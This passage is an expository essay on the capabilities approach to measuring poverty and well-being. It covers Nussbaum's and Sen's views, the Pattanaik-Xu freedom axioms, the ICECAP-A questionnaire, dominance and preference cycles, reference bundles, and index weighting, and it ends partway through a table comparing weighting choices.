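Nussbaum's list invites the complaint that an American philosopher is telling people in other cultures how to live. Her main reply is that she asks governments to secure capabilities and leaves people free not to use them. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States, believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. A woman who believes that women should live in seclusion can endorse liberties that she will hardly use herself. Nations can also interpret the items differently, so Germany may restrict speech in ways that would be wrong in the United States. Nussbaum also wants to persuade governments to adopt her list, not force them to.

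These replies mostly answer the charge of paternalism, at least for adults, but they do less to show that the list is complete. Alkire suggests starting village discussions from a rough checklist by the philosopher John Finnis, which includes peace with God or with some other source of meaning beyond the human. Nussbaum protects religious freedom under other headings but has no separate item for this kind of peace. Someone who thought it the most important thing in life could reasonably find her list too secular. It is also unclear how that person could get the list changed, since Nussbaum says changes should depend on the quality of the arguments, not on how many people support them.

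Sen's procedure isn't neutral either. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen assumes deliberation is valuable before any deliberation has shown that it is. People who take their values from tradition or religious authority might reject the procedure as firmly as others reject the list.

Leaving the list open also risks letting the powerful decide what goes on it. Nussbaum notes that many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens and ignored violence against them, so a society that consults its traditions may leave out bodily integrity. Lists with wide official support can have a similar problem. Heads of state agreed on the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty. Alkire also notes that the people most likely to join public debates may not be poor.

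Sen can answer that a discussion which excludes women or the poor fails his test. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it gives little help to a researcher who has an old survey and no way to organise a free debate. She would probably do best to start from a substantial list, such as Nussbaum's or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, let the people she is studying change it, and publish her reasons for what she measures. The designers of the Human Development Index gave their reasons for choosing income, basic education and survival, so critics could argue with them, though only if they had heard of the index and were free to speak.

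## Inferring what people can do from what they are seen to do

After choosing a list of capabilities, a researcher still has to find out who has them, usually from a household survey. The survey may record that a woman ate one meal yesterday, left school at eleven and did not vote. These facts describe her functionings, or what she actually did. The researcher wants to know what she could have done, such as eat more or stay in school longer, but interviewers don't observe the options she didn't take.

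Sen put the problem formally in his 1985 monograph *Commodities and Capabilities*, whose notation Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, explains. Call the goods a person has x. A function c turns goods into their characteristics, such as the calories in a loaf, which are the same whoever eats it. A second function, f, turns those characteristics into functionings, and depends on the person's conversion factors. What the person achieves is then

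b = f(c(x))

where b is a bundle of functionings, such as how well-nourished and how mobile she is. She could also have used her goods in other ways, or obtained other goods. If F contains every way in which she could use goods, and X every collection of goods she could obtain, her capability set is

Q = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }

The survey records b, which is only one member of the capability set Q. The starving woman and the fasting man in Sen's example have the same b as far as nourishment goes, but very different capability sets.

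### What is a set of options worth?

Even a researcher who could observe all of Q would have to decide which of two sets is better. This is easy when one set contains everything in the other and more, but usually each contains something that the other lacks.

Sen's simplest method, elementary evaluation, values a capability set by its best element. If people always choose the best option they have, researchers can value the set from survey data on what people chose. But this method ignores freedom of choice. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. Elementary evaluation gives the same value to a society where engineering is the only job open to her and to one where she picks it from a wide range. People also don't always choose what is best for themselves. A mother who skips meals so that her children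 can eat has a better option for her own nourishment than the one the survey records.

The other simple method is to count the options. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to it:

1. If two people have only one option each, they are equally free, whatever the options are.
2. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
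3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing an option they share.

To see why, take four ways of getting to work. By the first axiom, someone who can only walk is as free as someone who can only take the bus. Add cycling to both sets, and the third axiom makes {walk, cycle} equal in freedom to {bus, cycle}. Likewise, {cycle} equals {train}, so adding the bus to both makes {bus, cycle} equal to {bus, train}. So {walk, cycle} equals {bus, train}, and the same steps work for any two pairs, and then for larger sets of equal size. The second and third axioms together ensure that an extra option always adds freedom, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

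Pattanaik and Xu called this counting principle "naive". Sen objected to the first axiom with the example of a woman who wants to walk home from her office. The axiom implies that she is as free when she can only hop home on one leg as when she can only walk. Counting also implies that she would be freer if she could choose between hopping and crawling than if she could only walk. A trivial or terrible option adds as much freedom as an important one. Sen doubted that adding the option of being beheaded at dawn would make anyone freer.

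Foster traced the result to the same axiom. He weakened the other two to require only that a new option never reduces freedom and that adding the same option to two sets never overturns their ranking. The only rankings that satisfied all three axioms were those that count options up to some limit. He interpreted the theorem as showing how little we can say about freedom when we know nothing about the quality of the options. A researcher studying poverty does know something about their quality, since she has already chosen a list of capabilities that matter.

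A better reason to value options a person doesn't take is that she may not yet know what she will want. If Jill might come to prefer teaching to engineering, having both careers open is worth more to her than having just one, even though she will follow only one. Foster ranks one set of options at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might turn out to have. If the order of the sets depends on which preference she turns out to have, he leaves them unranked.

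Keiding (2018), in *Capabilities and Nontrivial Indices of Health-Related Quality of Life*, values a set of options by averaging the value of its best option over the preferences a person might have. To adapt his example, suppose Ann can have up to 1.5 units of career success, up to 1 unit of family life, or a mixture with less of each. Beth can have 1 unit of both at once. If each woman is equally likely to care only about career or only about family, Ann's set is worth (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 and Beth's is worth 1. Beth gets no credit for being able to have both, because neither preference values the combination. If each woman will instead care equally about both, and we value a life by the average of its two parts, Ann's set is worth 0.75 and Beth's is still worth 1. The method can therefore reflect that some options cannot be had together, but only if the preferences considered include wanting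 both.

Of these rankings, only elementary evaluation can be calculated from b alone, and only if people choose what is best. The economist Marc Fleurbaey would avoid ranking sets. As Schokkaert reports, he thinks researchers can capture the freedoms that matter by describing people's lives and circumstances more fully. To find out whether someone is free from avoidable disease, for example, they could record her health, her access to medical care and the state of public health where she lives. Fleurbaey also argues that if we compare only sets, we treat two people with the same options as equally advantaged, even when one ends up much worse off. We then hold the worse-off person fully responsible for a choice she may have been badly equipped to make.

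### Shortfalls that hardly anyone would choose

Fleurbaey's proposal requires a lot of information about each person. Researchers with less information can still make a simpler inference. Very few people choose to be malnourished or to drink dirty water, so someone a survey finds in either situation probably had no real opportunity to avoid it. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index counts people's deprivations using household surveys, which are evidence about capability only if researchers make this kind of inference.

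*Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter on measuring poverty in several dimensions, lists four assumptions that the inference needs:

- Each indicator measures a functioning or a capability, or is a good proxy for one.
- People generally value reaching the deprivation cutoff, the level below which someone counts as deprived in that indicator.
- The weights reflect a defensible view of how much each deprivation matters.
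- The poverty cutoff, which sets how many deprivations make a person poor, picks out people who lack capabilities.

The data also have to be accurate, and the poor people who lack something have to be people who would value having it.

Under these assumptions, adding up a person's deprivations resembles Pattanaik and Xu's method, except that it counts unfreedoms instead of freedoms. Sen's objection about beheading no longer applies, because people have reason to value everything on the list. The chapter also cites Sudhir Anand and Sen's argument that people can agree more easily on a few unfreedoms than on a large set of freedoms.

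The fourth assumption is partly meant to handle voluntary abstention. A man who is fasting but has a decent house, clean water and an education has only one deprivation, so a measure that requires several will not count him as poor. But it will also miss a woman whose only deprivation is involuntary hunger.

The inference is less accurate when more of the people who go without something do so by choice. Suppose 100 people in a district are undernourished and 5 of them are fasting. A researcher who concludes that all 100 lack the capability to be well-nourished will be right about 95. If 600 people did not attend a public meeting and 400 of them had no wish to go, the same reasoning will be right about only 200. The method is therefore much better suited to hunger than to politics, leisure or religion, which are also on Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

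The method can also mislead when people have to choose between two deprivations. If the single parent described earlier stays at home with her children, she could have avoided being short of money only by leaving them without enough care, so it would be wrong to conclude that she is not deprived. Under this method, someone who reaches every cutoff also counts as not deprived, even if she had no choice about how she lives.

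Rehabilitation researchers have used a more individual version of this inference. *Effectiveness of the capability approach in rehabilitation for persons with neuromuscular diseases* (2025) starts from the premise that no instrument can determine all of a person's possible capabilities. The researchers therefore asked each patient to name three to five everyday activities they had trouble with, and to rate from 1 to 10 how well they could do each one and how satisfied they were with it. The researchers took a change in these ratings to imply a change in capability. Because patients chose the activities, and hardly anyone would list something they didn't want to do, it is less likely that they were choosing not to do them. But a patient might also do more because a therapist has encouraged her to use abilities she already had.

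### Asking people what they are able to do

According to Schokkaert, the economist Paul Anand and his colleagues first searched an existing survey, the British Household Panel Survey, to see how much of Nussbaum's list its questions about opportunity covered. It included some suitable questions, such as whether people had access to transport when they needed it. For senses, imagination and thought they had to make do with level of education, and for several other capabilities they found nothing. They then wrote their own questionnaire, with more than 60 indicators, which became the basis of national surveys in the United Kingdom and Argentina. Schokkaert concludes that researchers probably cannot get people to list all their options, but can ask them about their abilities and the constraints they face in one part of life at a time.

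Health economists needed a much shorter questionnaire, and the ICECAP-A, which measures capability in adults, has only five questions. Its designers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives and then another 18 about wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The questions cover stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, and use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have". Respondents answer each one by picking one of four levels, from no capability to full capability.

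*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) turns the answers into a score using a survey of 413 British adults. Each person read descriptions of 16 imaginary lives, such as one with full autonomy and achievement, middling stability, and little attachment or enjoyment. For each life, they said which of the five features was the best thing about it and which was the worst. A level of a feature counts for more the more often people picked it as best and the less often they picked it as worst. Flynn and colleagues then rescaled the results so that a person at the bottom level of every feature scores 0 and a person at the top level of every feature scores 1.

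| Attribute | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

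A person who answers 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, scores about 0.32. If her answers rise to 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2, she scores about 0.82. Moving from no attachment to a little adds 0.12, while moving from level 3 to level 4 of attachment adds only 0.04, so the scale gives most weight to improvements from the lowest level.

The score is a simple sum because the best-worst method cannot show whether one capability matters more when another is missing. The questions also treat each capability separately, so the single parent's answers would not reveal that she has to choose between work and care.

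Two of the five questions, about feeling settled and about enjoyment, nearly ask how content a person is, so someone who has learned to want little because of hardship might score well on them. The weights may have a similar problem. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people gave less importance to attachment and more to stability and autonomy. Perhaps people who care less about company are more often alone, or perhaps lonely people have stopped caring about what they can't have. Each person was surveyed only once, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

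When people are asked about their capabilities, they may describe what they do instead of what they can do. In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al‐Janabi (2017) asked relatives of people who had had meningitis about both, under each of the five headings, and 943 of them gave usable answers. The two answers matched in 86 percent of cases, while capability was higher in 12 percent and, illogically, lower in 2 percent. About a third of the people who answered every question reported more capability than functioning under at least one heading, most often achievement (17 percent) and least often attachment (8 percent).

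The 86 percent is hard to interpret. Hardly anyone turns down security or affection, so people may achieve as much of both as they can. In that case, asking about functionings would do nearly as well. Alternatively, respondents may not have noticed the difference between the questions. People with degrees reported much the same functionings as people without them but higher capabilities, which could mean that education gives people more choice or that it helps them understand questionnaires.

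People in poor health were more likely than healthy people to report that they could do more than they did (19 percent versus 8 percent for enjoyment). Al‐Janabi did not ask why, but he suggests that some may have been thinking of what they could do before they fell ill, or might do in the future. If so, they reported capabilities they did not have at the time, and a comparison based on their answers would understate their deprivation.

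In *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer’s disease and Lewy body dementia*, Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people with dementia to think aloud while filling in four questionnaires. Participants made errors on 18.3 percent of the items in the ICECAP-O, the version for older people, and on 13.7 percent in a version for people near the end of life. On two questionnaires about health and daily functioning, the rates were 8.4 and 5.1 percent. Of the 82 errors, 42 came from not understanding the question and only 4 from memory failures. "Doing things that make you feel valued" caused most of the difficulty in the ICECAP-O, and several people didn't know what "dignity" meant.

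There were too few participants for the exact rates to be very informative, but the transcripts show how hard it is to separate ability from activity. One participant said he didn't do a lot of things, then rated his ability to do things for fun as excellent. Kinchin and colleagues give this as an example of people's difficulty with the question, but someone with more capability than functioning should also answer this way. Relatives could be asked instead, but Kinchin and colleagues note that they often agree only moderately with the person concerned, especially about enjoyment and control.

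Translation adds another difficulty. The Chinese version of the ICECAP-A replaces love and friendship with "kindness". *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* (2025) used it to survey Chinese parents, but had to score their answers with the British weights because China had none of its own. The weight given to kindness therefore depended on how British adults had valued love, friendship and support. Hungary does have its own weights, which *The Validation of the Parental Self-Efficacy Scale for Diabetes Management* (2025) used.

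### Estimating conversion factors

Researchers can also try to estimate the function f from data on many people. If they knew how income, disability and surroundings combine to produce a functioning, they could work out what a person would be able to achieve with a given income, without asking her. Schokkaert found almost no research that did this with a full model of how people achieve their functionings. One exception he names is the work of the economist Wiebke Kuklys, who in 2005 estimated such a model from data on individuals.

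Suppose a survey scores how comfortably people live, doubling a person's income raises the score by 10 points, and disabled people score 5 points lower than other people with the same income. A disabled person then needs 2^(5/10), or about 1.41, times as much income as other people to live equally comfortably. If the poverty line is £10,000 for everyone else, it should be about £14,100 for disabled people. A disabled person with £12,000 is therefore poor, even though she would not be poor according to official figures based on income alone.

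The accuracy of the estimate depends on the score. If the survey asks people how satisfied they are with their living standard, and disabled people have learned to expect less, the gap might shrink from 5 points to 2. They would then appear to need only 15 percent more income, and the people who had adapted most would get the least help. An objective score, such as whether a home is warm, avoids this problem but can count voluntary abstention as deprivation, because some people would rather spend their money on something else. The estimated effect of disability also includes any difference in tastes that the researcher has not measured. Finally, the estimate is an average, and two people with the same diagnosis may have very different needs.

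Basu's point that one person's options depend on what others choose is a further difficulty for both statistical estimates and questionnaires. A model might show that an extra £4,100 would let a disabled person rent an accessible flat. But if the town has 50 such flats and 500 people who need one, this could be true of any one applicant without being true of all of them together. Likewise, all 500 might truthfully answer on a questionnaire that they could rent a flat if they wanted to. Records of what people do are safer in this respect, because everything they show people doing at the same time must have been possible at the same time.

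## Comparing two people without weights

Suppose a researcher has overcome these difficulties and knows exactly how well nourished two people are, how well they read and how easily they get around. If each is ahead in something, she still cannot say who is better off overall. The indexing problem is how to turn achievements in several dimensions into one ranking, and it arose in Rawls's theory of justice before it arose in Sen's.

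Rawls faced the problem because his list of primary goods has several items and his theory gives priority to whoever is worst off. As Fleurbaey explains in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006), Rawls thought the problem was smaller than it looked. In a just society everyone has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, so only income, wealth and the powers of office are left to compare. People who are better off usually have more of all of these, so comparing them doesn't require weights. Rawls needed weights only for the least advantaged. He proposed to find them by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of that group to prefer, and he admitted that this relied on intuition.

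In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he is worse off than a healthy man with the same income, Rawls has to add health to his list of primary goods, and then someone has to decide how much wealth makes up for how much illness. Rawls had turned to primary goods partly to avoid comparing people's utilities, but Arrow thought that weighing several goods against each other was "in principle as difficult".

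Rawls later said that the index was the answer to a moral and practical question about sharing and did not measure anything psychological. He rejected a proposal by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm to compare people by deep preferences they all share, because he thought citizens' ideas of a good life were incommensurable. His account explains what the index is for, but Arrow could still ask what the weights should be.

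Sen's capabilities have the same difficulty. He conceded in 1979 that indexing them was much like indexing primary goods. He thought that preferences most people share would settle some comparisons, but that the rest would have to be settled by a society's conventions about what matters most, so the weights would vary between cultures.

### Dominance and the intersection approach

Some comparisons need no weights. According to the principle of dominance, a person who has more than another in every dimension is better off. Sen uses a slightly stronger version, which requires only that the person have more in one dimension and no less in any other. Both versions assume only that everyone agrees on the list of dimensions and that more of each is better.

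Sen's intersection approach can rank pairs of people that dominance cannot. A researcher specifies a range of acceptable weights and keeps only the rankings that hold under every set of weights in that range. Narrowing the range can let her rank more pairs. If she accepts all positive weights, only the dominance rankings remain.

Four children are scored from 0 to 100 on nourishment and reading. Two of them, Maya and Omar, have the same scores as the girl and boy in the earlier example.

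| Child | Nourishment | Reading | Total if nourishment counts for 40% | Total if nourishment counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 40 | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Omar | 90 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Lena | 60 | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| Tariq | 35 | 30 | 32 | 33 |

Dominance settles three of the six pairs of children, because Tariq is behind each of the others in both dimensions. If everyone accepts that nourishment should count for between 40 and 60 percent, Lena also ranks below Maya and Omar. Only Maya and Omar remain unranked relative to each other, since Maya is ahead if nourishment counts for less than half and Omar is ahead if it counts for more.

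Someone who wants to help the most deprived child first can pick Tariq without choosing any weights, much as Rawls hoped. But if Tariq had scored 95 in reading, dominance would not settle any of the six comparisons.

Dominance also ranks fewer pairs of people as the list of dimensions gets longer. If people's scores in different dimensions were unrelated, one of any two people would be ahead in every dimension half the time with two dimensions, but only once in 512 times with ten, the length of Nussbaum's list. Disadvantages often occur together, so dominance should rank more pairs than this in practice. Sen expected it to be useful for comparing the very rich with the very poor, and for judging a society that had improved in every respect.

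He accepted that some pairs remain unranked, and wrote, "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." Knowing that people have become better nourished but worse housed can be useful even if nobody can say whether they are better off overall.

### Ann and Ben

We scored all four children with the same range of weights. Sen also describes "self-evaluation", in which people judge their own standard of living by their own values. Combining the two ideas leads to a contradiction if we accept Ann's own view of which of two lives would be better for her and use dominance to compare her with Ben.

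Suppose that x measures how much free time a person has and y measures how freely she can travel. Ann cares more about free time and values a bundle (x, y) at 3x + y. Ben cares more about travel and values it at x + 3y. These numbers record only the order in which each of them ranks bundles, so they don't tell us whether Ann is happier than Ben. Now consider four judgments:

1. Ann is better off with (4, 1) than with (2, 5), because she values them at 13 and 11.
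2. Ann with (2, 5) is better off than Ben with (1, 4), because she has more of both.
3. Ben is better off with (1, 4) than with (5, 2), because he values them at 13 and 11.
4. Ben with (5, 2) is better off than Ann with (4, 1), because he has more of both.

Together, the judgments imply that Ann with (4, 1) is better off than Ann with (4, 1). None of the four situations is the worst, because each is better than one of the others.

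The problem can arise in practice even though Ann cannot have two bundles at once. A survey might include two people with Ann's values and two with Ben's, each in a different one of the four situations. If two people with the same values and the same bundle are equally well off, the cycle runs through all four.

A cycle also arises with any two bundles that Ann and Ben rank in opposite orders, such as (4, 1) and (2, 5). Ben's options can be slightly more than the bundle Ann prefers and slightly less than the bundle he prefers. If the changes are small enough, he will still rank the two in the same order, and dominance will complete the cycle. The same would be true of any such pair if Ann's weights were 1.1 and 1 and Ben's were 1 and 1.1.

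Fleurbaey proved this formally. He assumes that people's rankings are continuous, meaning that a strict preference still holds after a small enough change in the bundles. A ranking of people's situations can then respect both dominance and everyone's own values only if everyone ranks the bundles in the same order. If people may have any values at all, dominance can apply only within a "thin" collection of bundles, in which one of any two bundles has at least as much of everything as the other. People who want more of everything all rank the bundles in such a collection in the same order.

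The intersection approach keeps every ranking that all acceptable weights support, so it includes dominance. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, conclude that the approach solves the indexing problem only when people have identical preferences.

Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found the same conflict in comparisons of functionings. Their principle of minimal relativism requires only a little respect for differences in values. It is enough that there could be two people and two bundles such that one person is better off with the first bundle and the other with the second. Their weak dominance principle requires that someone with more of one functioning and no less of any other is at least as well off. No ranking can satisfy both principles if it is also continuous and transitive.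 (It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as well off as B, and B as C, A is at least as well off as C.)

Pattanaik and Xu apply their result to the norms of communities as well as the values of individuals. This matters for Sen, who distrusted individual desires but expected the weights to differ between cultures. If Ann and Ben lived in different countries and each were judged by their own country's conventions, the same cycle would arise.

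Tungodden and Vallentyne show in *Liberal Resourcism* that the contradiction doesn't require full dominance. It is enough to assume that any two people with the same bundle are equally well off. Ann is better off with (4, 1) than with (2, 5). With (2, 5), she is as well off as Ben would be with (2, 5). Ben prefers (2, 5) to (4, 1), so he would be better off with (2, 5). With (4, 1), he would be as well off as Ann is with (4, 1), so Ann is again better off than herself. The contradiction arises because we compare different people by their bundles alone, but compare each person's own possible lives by that person's values.

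### Is dominance worth keeping?

Tungodden and Vallentyne think we should give up dominance. They imagine one person who has 100 oranges and 1 apple and cares almost only about apples, and another who has 99 oranges and no apples and cares almost only about oranges. The apple lover has more of both, but it is hard to believe that she is better off. Sen had written that the intersection approach could take us "quite a distance", and they reply that it takes us too far.

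The example is convincing about fruit but less so about hunger and homelessness, because people disagree less about how much these matter. A man who is hungrier and worse housed than his neighbour also seems to have the stronger claim to help, whether he minds the hunger or the poor housing more.

Using dominance to reduce inequality can still conflict with what people prefer. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, studied transfers from a person with more to a person with less that leave the giver ahead. Each transfer looks like an improvement, but when people's values differ, a series of these transfers, combined with changes that everyone prefers, can end in a distribution that everyone likes less than the original. When the stock of goods is fixed, this can happen with three people but not with two.

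Fleurbaey and Trannoy would still use dominance where nobody has reliable information about people's preferences, or where using that information would be wrong. In some poor countries, for instance, a black market in kidneys reveals how little poor people will accept for one, and few of us would want that to affect how we judge their welfare. Researchers with an ordinary household survey have a practical reason to use dominance, because they usually don't know what each person values. But that doesn't make the dominance ranking of Ann and Ben correct, since Ann would still disagree with it even if the researchers couldn't tell.

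### Arneson's dilemma

The philosopher Richard Arneson posed the choice of weights as a dilemma for Rawls. If the index gives everyone the same weights, people with unusual values can complain that their lives are being judged by someone else's idea of a good life, which philosophers call perfectionism. For example, if x and y each have a weight of 1, Ann scores 5 with (4, 1) and 7 with (2, 5), so the index would count a move from the first to the second as a gain for her, although she would regard it as a loss.

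If the index instead follows each person's own values, Rawls's theory seems to become a form of welfarism, and it would again matter whether a disabled man was cheerful.

The economist John Roemer suspected that there was a way out but gave no example. Fleurbaey supplies one by considering three conditions that we might place on a ranking:

- **Respect for people's own rankings.** If Ann regards two bundles as equally good, she is equally well off with either.
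- **Ordinal information only.** The ranking uses the order in which people place bundles and not how happy the bundles make them.
- **Independence.** A comparison of Ann's situation with Ben's uses only the utility that each has in that situation, and not how they rank it against other bundles.

A ranking that meets all three conditions is useless because it makes everyone who has anything at all equally well off, so we have to drop one of the conditions. We can stop requiring respect for people's own rankings and use common weights, or we can allow more than ordinal information and compare utilities directly. These are Arneson's two options, and Fleurbaey proves that they are close to the only ones if we keep independence. But we could also drop independence.

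We would then compare Ann with Ben by asking how each of them ranks their own life against some other life that neither is living. Fleurbaey argues that these rankings are relevant. Suppose everyone has a right to an equal share of society's resources, and Ann would rather have an equal share than what she has, but Ben would not. That is a good reason to think Ann is treated worse than Ben, and it doesn't require comparing their happiness.

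### The reference bundle

Fleurbaey's example of this third way comes from the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler. We choose a reference bundle r. For each person, we find the number λ that makes them indifferent between their actual situation and λ times r. Whoever has the higher λ is better off.

If r is (1, 1), both Ann and Ben value λ times r at 4λ. Ann values (4, 1) at 13, so her λ is 13/4, or 3.25. The next table gives λ for all four situations, and for two other reference bundles.

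| Situation | r = (1, 1) | r = (2, 1) | r = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann with (4, 1) | 3.25 | 1.86 | 2.60 |
| Ann with (2, 5) | 2.75 | 1.57 | 2.20 |
| Ben with (1, 4) | 3.25 | 2.60 | 1.86 |
| Ben with (5, 2) | 2.75 | 2.20 | 1.57 |

The cycle is gone, and each column agrees with how Ann and Ben rank their own two bundles, but dominance can now fail. With (1, 1) as the reference bundle, Ann with (2, 5) is worse off than Ben with (1, 4), although she has more of both. Dominance is certain to hold only between multiples of the reference bundle, so Ann with (3, 3) is better off than Ben with (2, 2). These multiples are a small part of all possible bundles, and Fleurbaey proves that any measure that respects people's own rankings and keeps this much of dominance must use ordinal information and give up independence.

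The method deals well with the cheerful disabled man. If Ben became twice as happy with every bundle, he would still rank them in the same order, so his λ would not change. The method deals less well with people who have come to care about different things because of hardship. Suppose that Ann has (4, 1), with more free time (x) than travel (y), and at first values the two equally. With (1, 1) as the reference bundle, her λ is 2.5. If she then comes to value free time three times as much as travel, her λ rises to 3.25, although nothing in her life has improved.

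The choice of reference bundle is a more serious problem. Ben is better off than Ann in every situation in the table if the bundle is (2, 1), and worse off in every situation if it is (1, 2). Ann especially likes a bundle with plenty of free time, so she needs less of that bundle to match her actual life, which makes her actual life look poor.

Tungodden and Vallentyne object that a single reference bundle cannot be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Ann's and Ben's values are mirror images, so it seems fair to say that Ann with (4, 1) and Ben with (1, 4) are equally well off. The reference bundle (1, 1) gives this result, but the other two do not, and people with other values would need a different bundle. Tungodden and Vallentyne would compare only people whose values have the same structure, as Ann's and Ben's do. This avoids both the cycle and the arbitrary reference bundle,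 but it leaves most people unranked, as they acknowledge. For example, they could not compare Ann with someone who judges her own life only by the lower of her two scores.

For measuring deprivation, leaving some pairs of people unranked seems worse than using a debatable reference bundle. A study of poverty might use the bundle in which a person is exactly at the deprivation cutoff in every dimension, which at least has a clear meaning. The researcher would still have to find out how each person ranks their own life against multiples of that bundle, and ordinary surveys don't collect that information.

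The reference bundle also helps show when dominance is safe. In the cycle, the person ahead by dominance leads by only 1 in each dimension. Suppose both dimensions run from 0 to 100, the reference bundle is (1, 1), and Ann leads Ben by g points in both. Her λ then exceeds his by at least g − (100 − g)/2, which is positive whenever g is more than a third of the scale. The same is true if Ben leads Ann. If we use dominance only for leads of 34 points or more, it will never conflict with the ranking by λ, and no cycle can arise. If their weights were 1.1 and 1, a lead of 5 points would be enough. This supports Sen's view that dominance works for comparing the very rich with the very poor, provided that people's values don't differ too much, but it gives little support to using dominance to rank poor people who are only slightly apart.

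### Comparing capability sets

Dominance looks more plausible for capability sets than for single bundles. If, for any bundle Ann could choose, Ben could choose one with more of everything, he seems better off than she is, regardless of what he actually chose. Fleurbaey notes that Chicago school economists held that two people who choose from the same set are equally well off, whatever their preferences.

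The cycle still arises when we compare capability sets. Suppose that each person's set contains one of the bundles in the example and every smaller bundle. If Ann's set is built on (2, 5), she can have any amount of x up to 2 and any amount of y up to 5, and she will choose (2, 5). Comparing the sets therefore gives the same four judgments as comparing the bundles. Fleurbaey shows that his theorem holds for sets in general, where one set dominates another if, for every option in the second, the first contains an option with more of everything.

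Fleurbaey values a set by its best option, as elementary evaluation does, but the conflict does not depend on that. Tungodden and Vallentyne point out that their results can be restated for opportunities. Two people who both value freedom can still disagree about which freedoms matter more. Counting the options in each set would remove this disagreement, but it would ignore what the options are.

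Fleurbaey grants that a badly composed set is less bad than a badly composed bundle, because it leaves the person some choice. Giving people sets that suit their values would be better still. If Ann's town offers her excellent transport but jobs that take up all her waking hours, she can choose among many journeys and still have no time for what she cares about most.

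## Setting weights across dimensions

Most researchers who build an index avoid the difficulties of dominance and reference bundles by giving everyone the same weights. They accept Arneson's complaint that this judges some people by values they don't share.

An index determines how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another, and the weight is only one of three choices that set this trade-off. A weight of one half on health therefore does not by itself mean that the index treats health as half of what matters.

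### A general index

Most of the indices in use are special cases of a formula that Decancq and Lugo (2010) give in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*. If a person's achievements in m dimensions are x₁ to xₘ, her score is

W = [w₁T₁(x₁)^β + … + wₘTₘ(xₘ)^β]^(1/β)

When β is 0, the exponent 1/β has no value, and the formula becomes

W = T₁(x₁)^w₁ × … × Tₘ(xₘ)^wₘ

The w's are the weights, which add up to 1. Each T is a transformation that puts a dimension on a common scale. Without it, a researcher would be adding dollars to years, and the dollars would outweigh the years simply because the numbers are larger. She might divide each person's income by the median, or subtract a minimum and divide by the range. She might also take logarithms so that a few very high incomes don't dominate.

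The number β sets how easily one dimension can substitute for another. If β is 1, the overall score is an ordinary weighted average, and a high score in one dimension can fully make up for a low score in another. As β falls, low scores count for more. At β = 0 the overall score is a geometric mean, and as β goes to minus infinity the overall score approaches the person's lowest transformed achievement, whatever the weights.

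We can now work out how much of dimension 2 the index would accept in return for one unit of dimension 1. A small increase in x₁ raises the sum inside the brackets at a rate of βw₁T₁^(β−1)T₁′, where T₁′ is the slope of the transformation. For x₂ the rate is βw₂T₂^(β−1)T₂′. The power 1/β outside the brackets affects both in the same proportion, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

trade-off = (w₁/w₂) × (T₁′/T₂′) × (T₂/T₁)^(1−β)

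The ratio of the weights equals the trade-off only if the other two factors multiply to 1. This happens when β is 1 and the two transformations are equally steep.

To measure deprivation with the same formula, a researcher replaces each achievement with the person's shortfall from a cutoff, as a share of the cutoff. Values of β above 1 emphasise the largest shortfalls. Suppose one person falls short by 50 percent in each of two equally weighted dimensions, and another by 90 percent and 10 percent. Both score 0.5 when β is 1, but the second person's score rises to 0.71 when β is 3. The United Nations used β = 3 in its Human Poverty Index, introduced in 1997.

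### One pair of people, several rankings

*Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008) compares a woman who earns $1,000 and has a life expectancy of 90 years with a man who earns $2,000 and has a life expectancy of 50. The median income is $2,500 and the median life expectancy is 80. Dividing by the medians gives the woman scores of 0.4 for income and 1.125 for life expectancy, and the man scores of 0.8 and 0.625.

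| Choices | Woman | Man | Income that makes up for losing a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, β = 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | $31 for either |
| Equal weights, β = 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | $11 for her, $40 for him |
| The minimum | 0.40 | 0.63 | Nothing for her, no amount for him |
| Three quarters of the weight on income, β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | $10 for either |
| Equal weights, β = 1, medians of $1,000 and 60 years | 1.25 | 1.42 | $17 for either |

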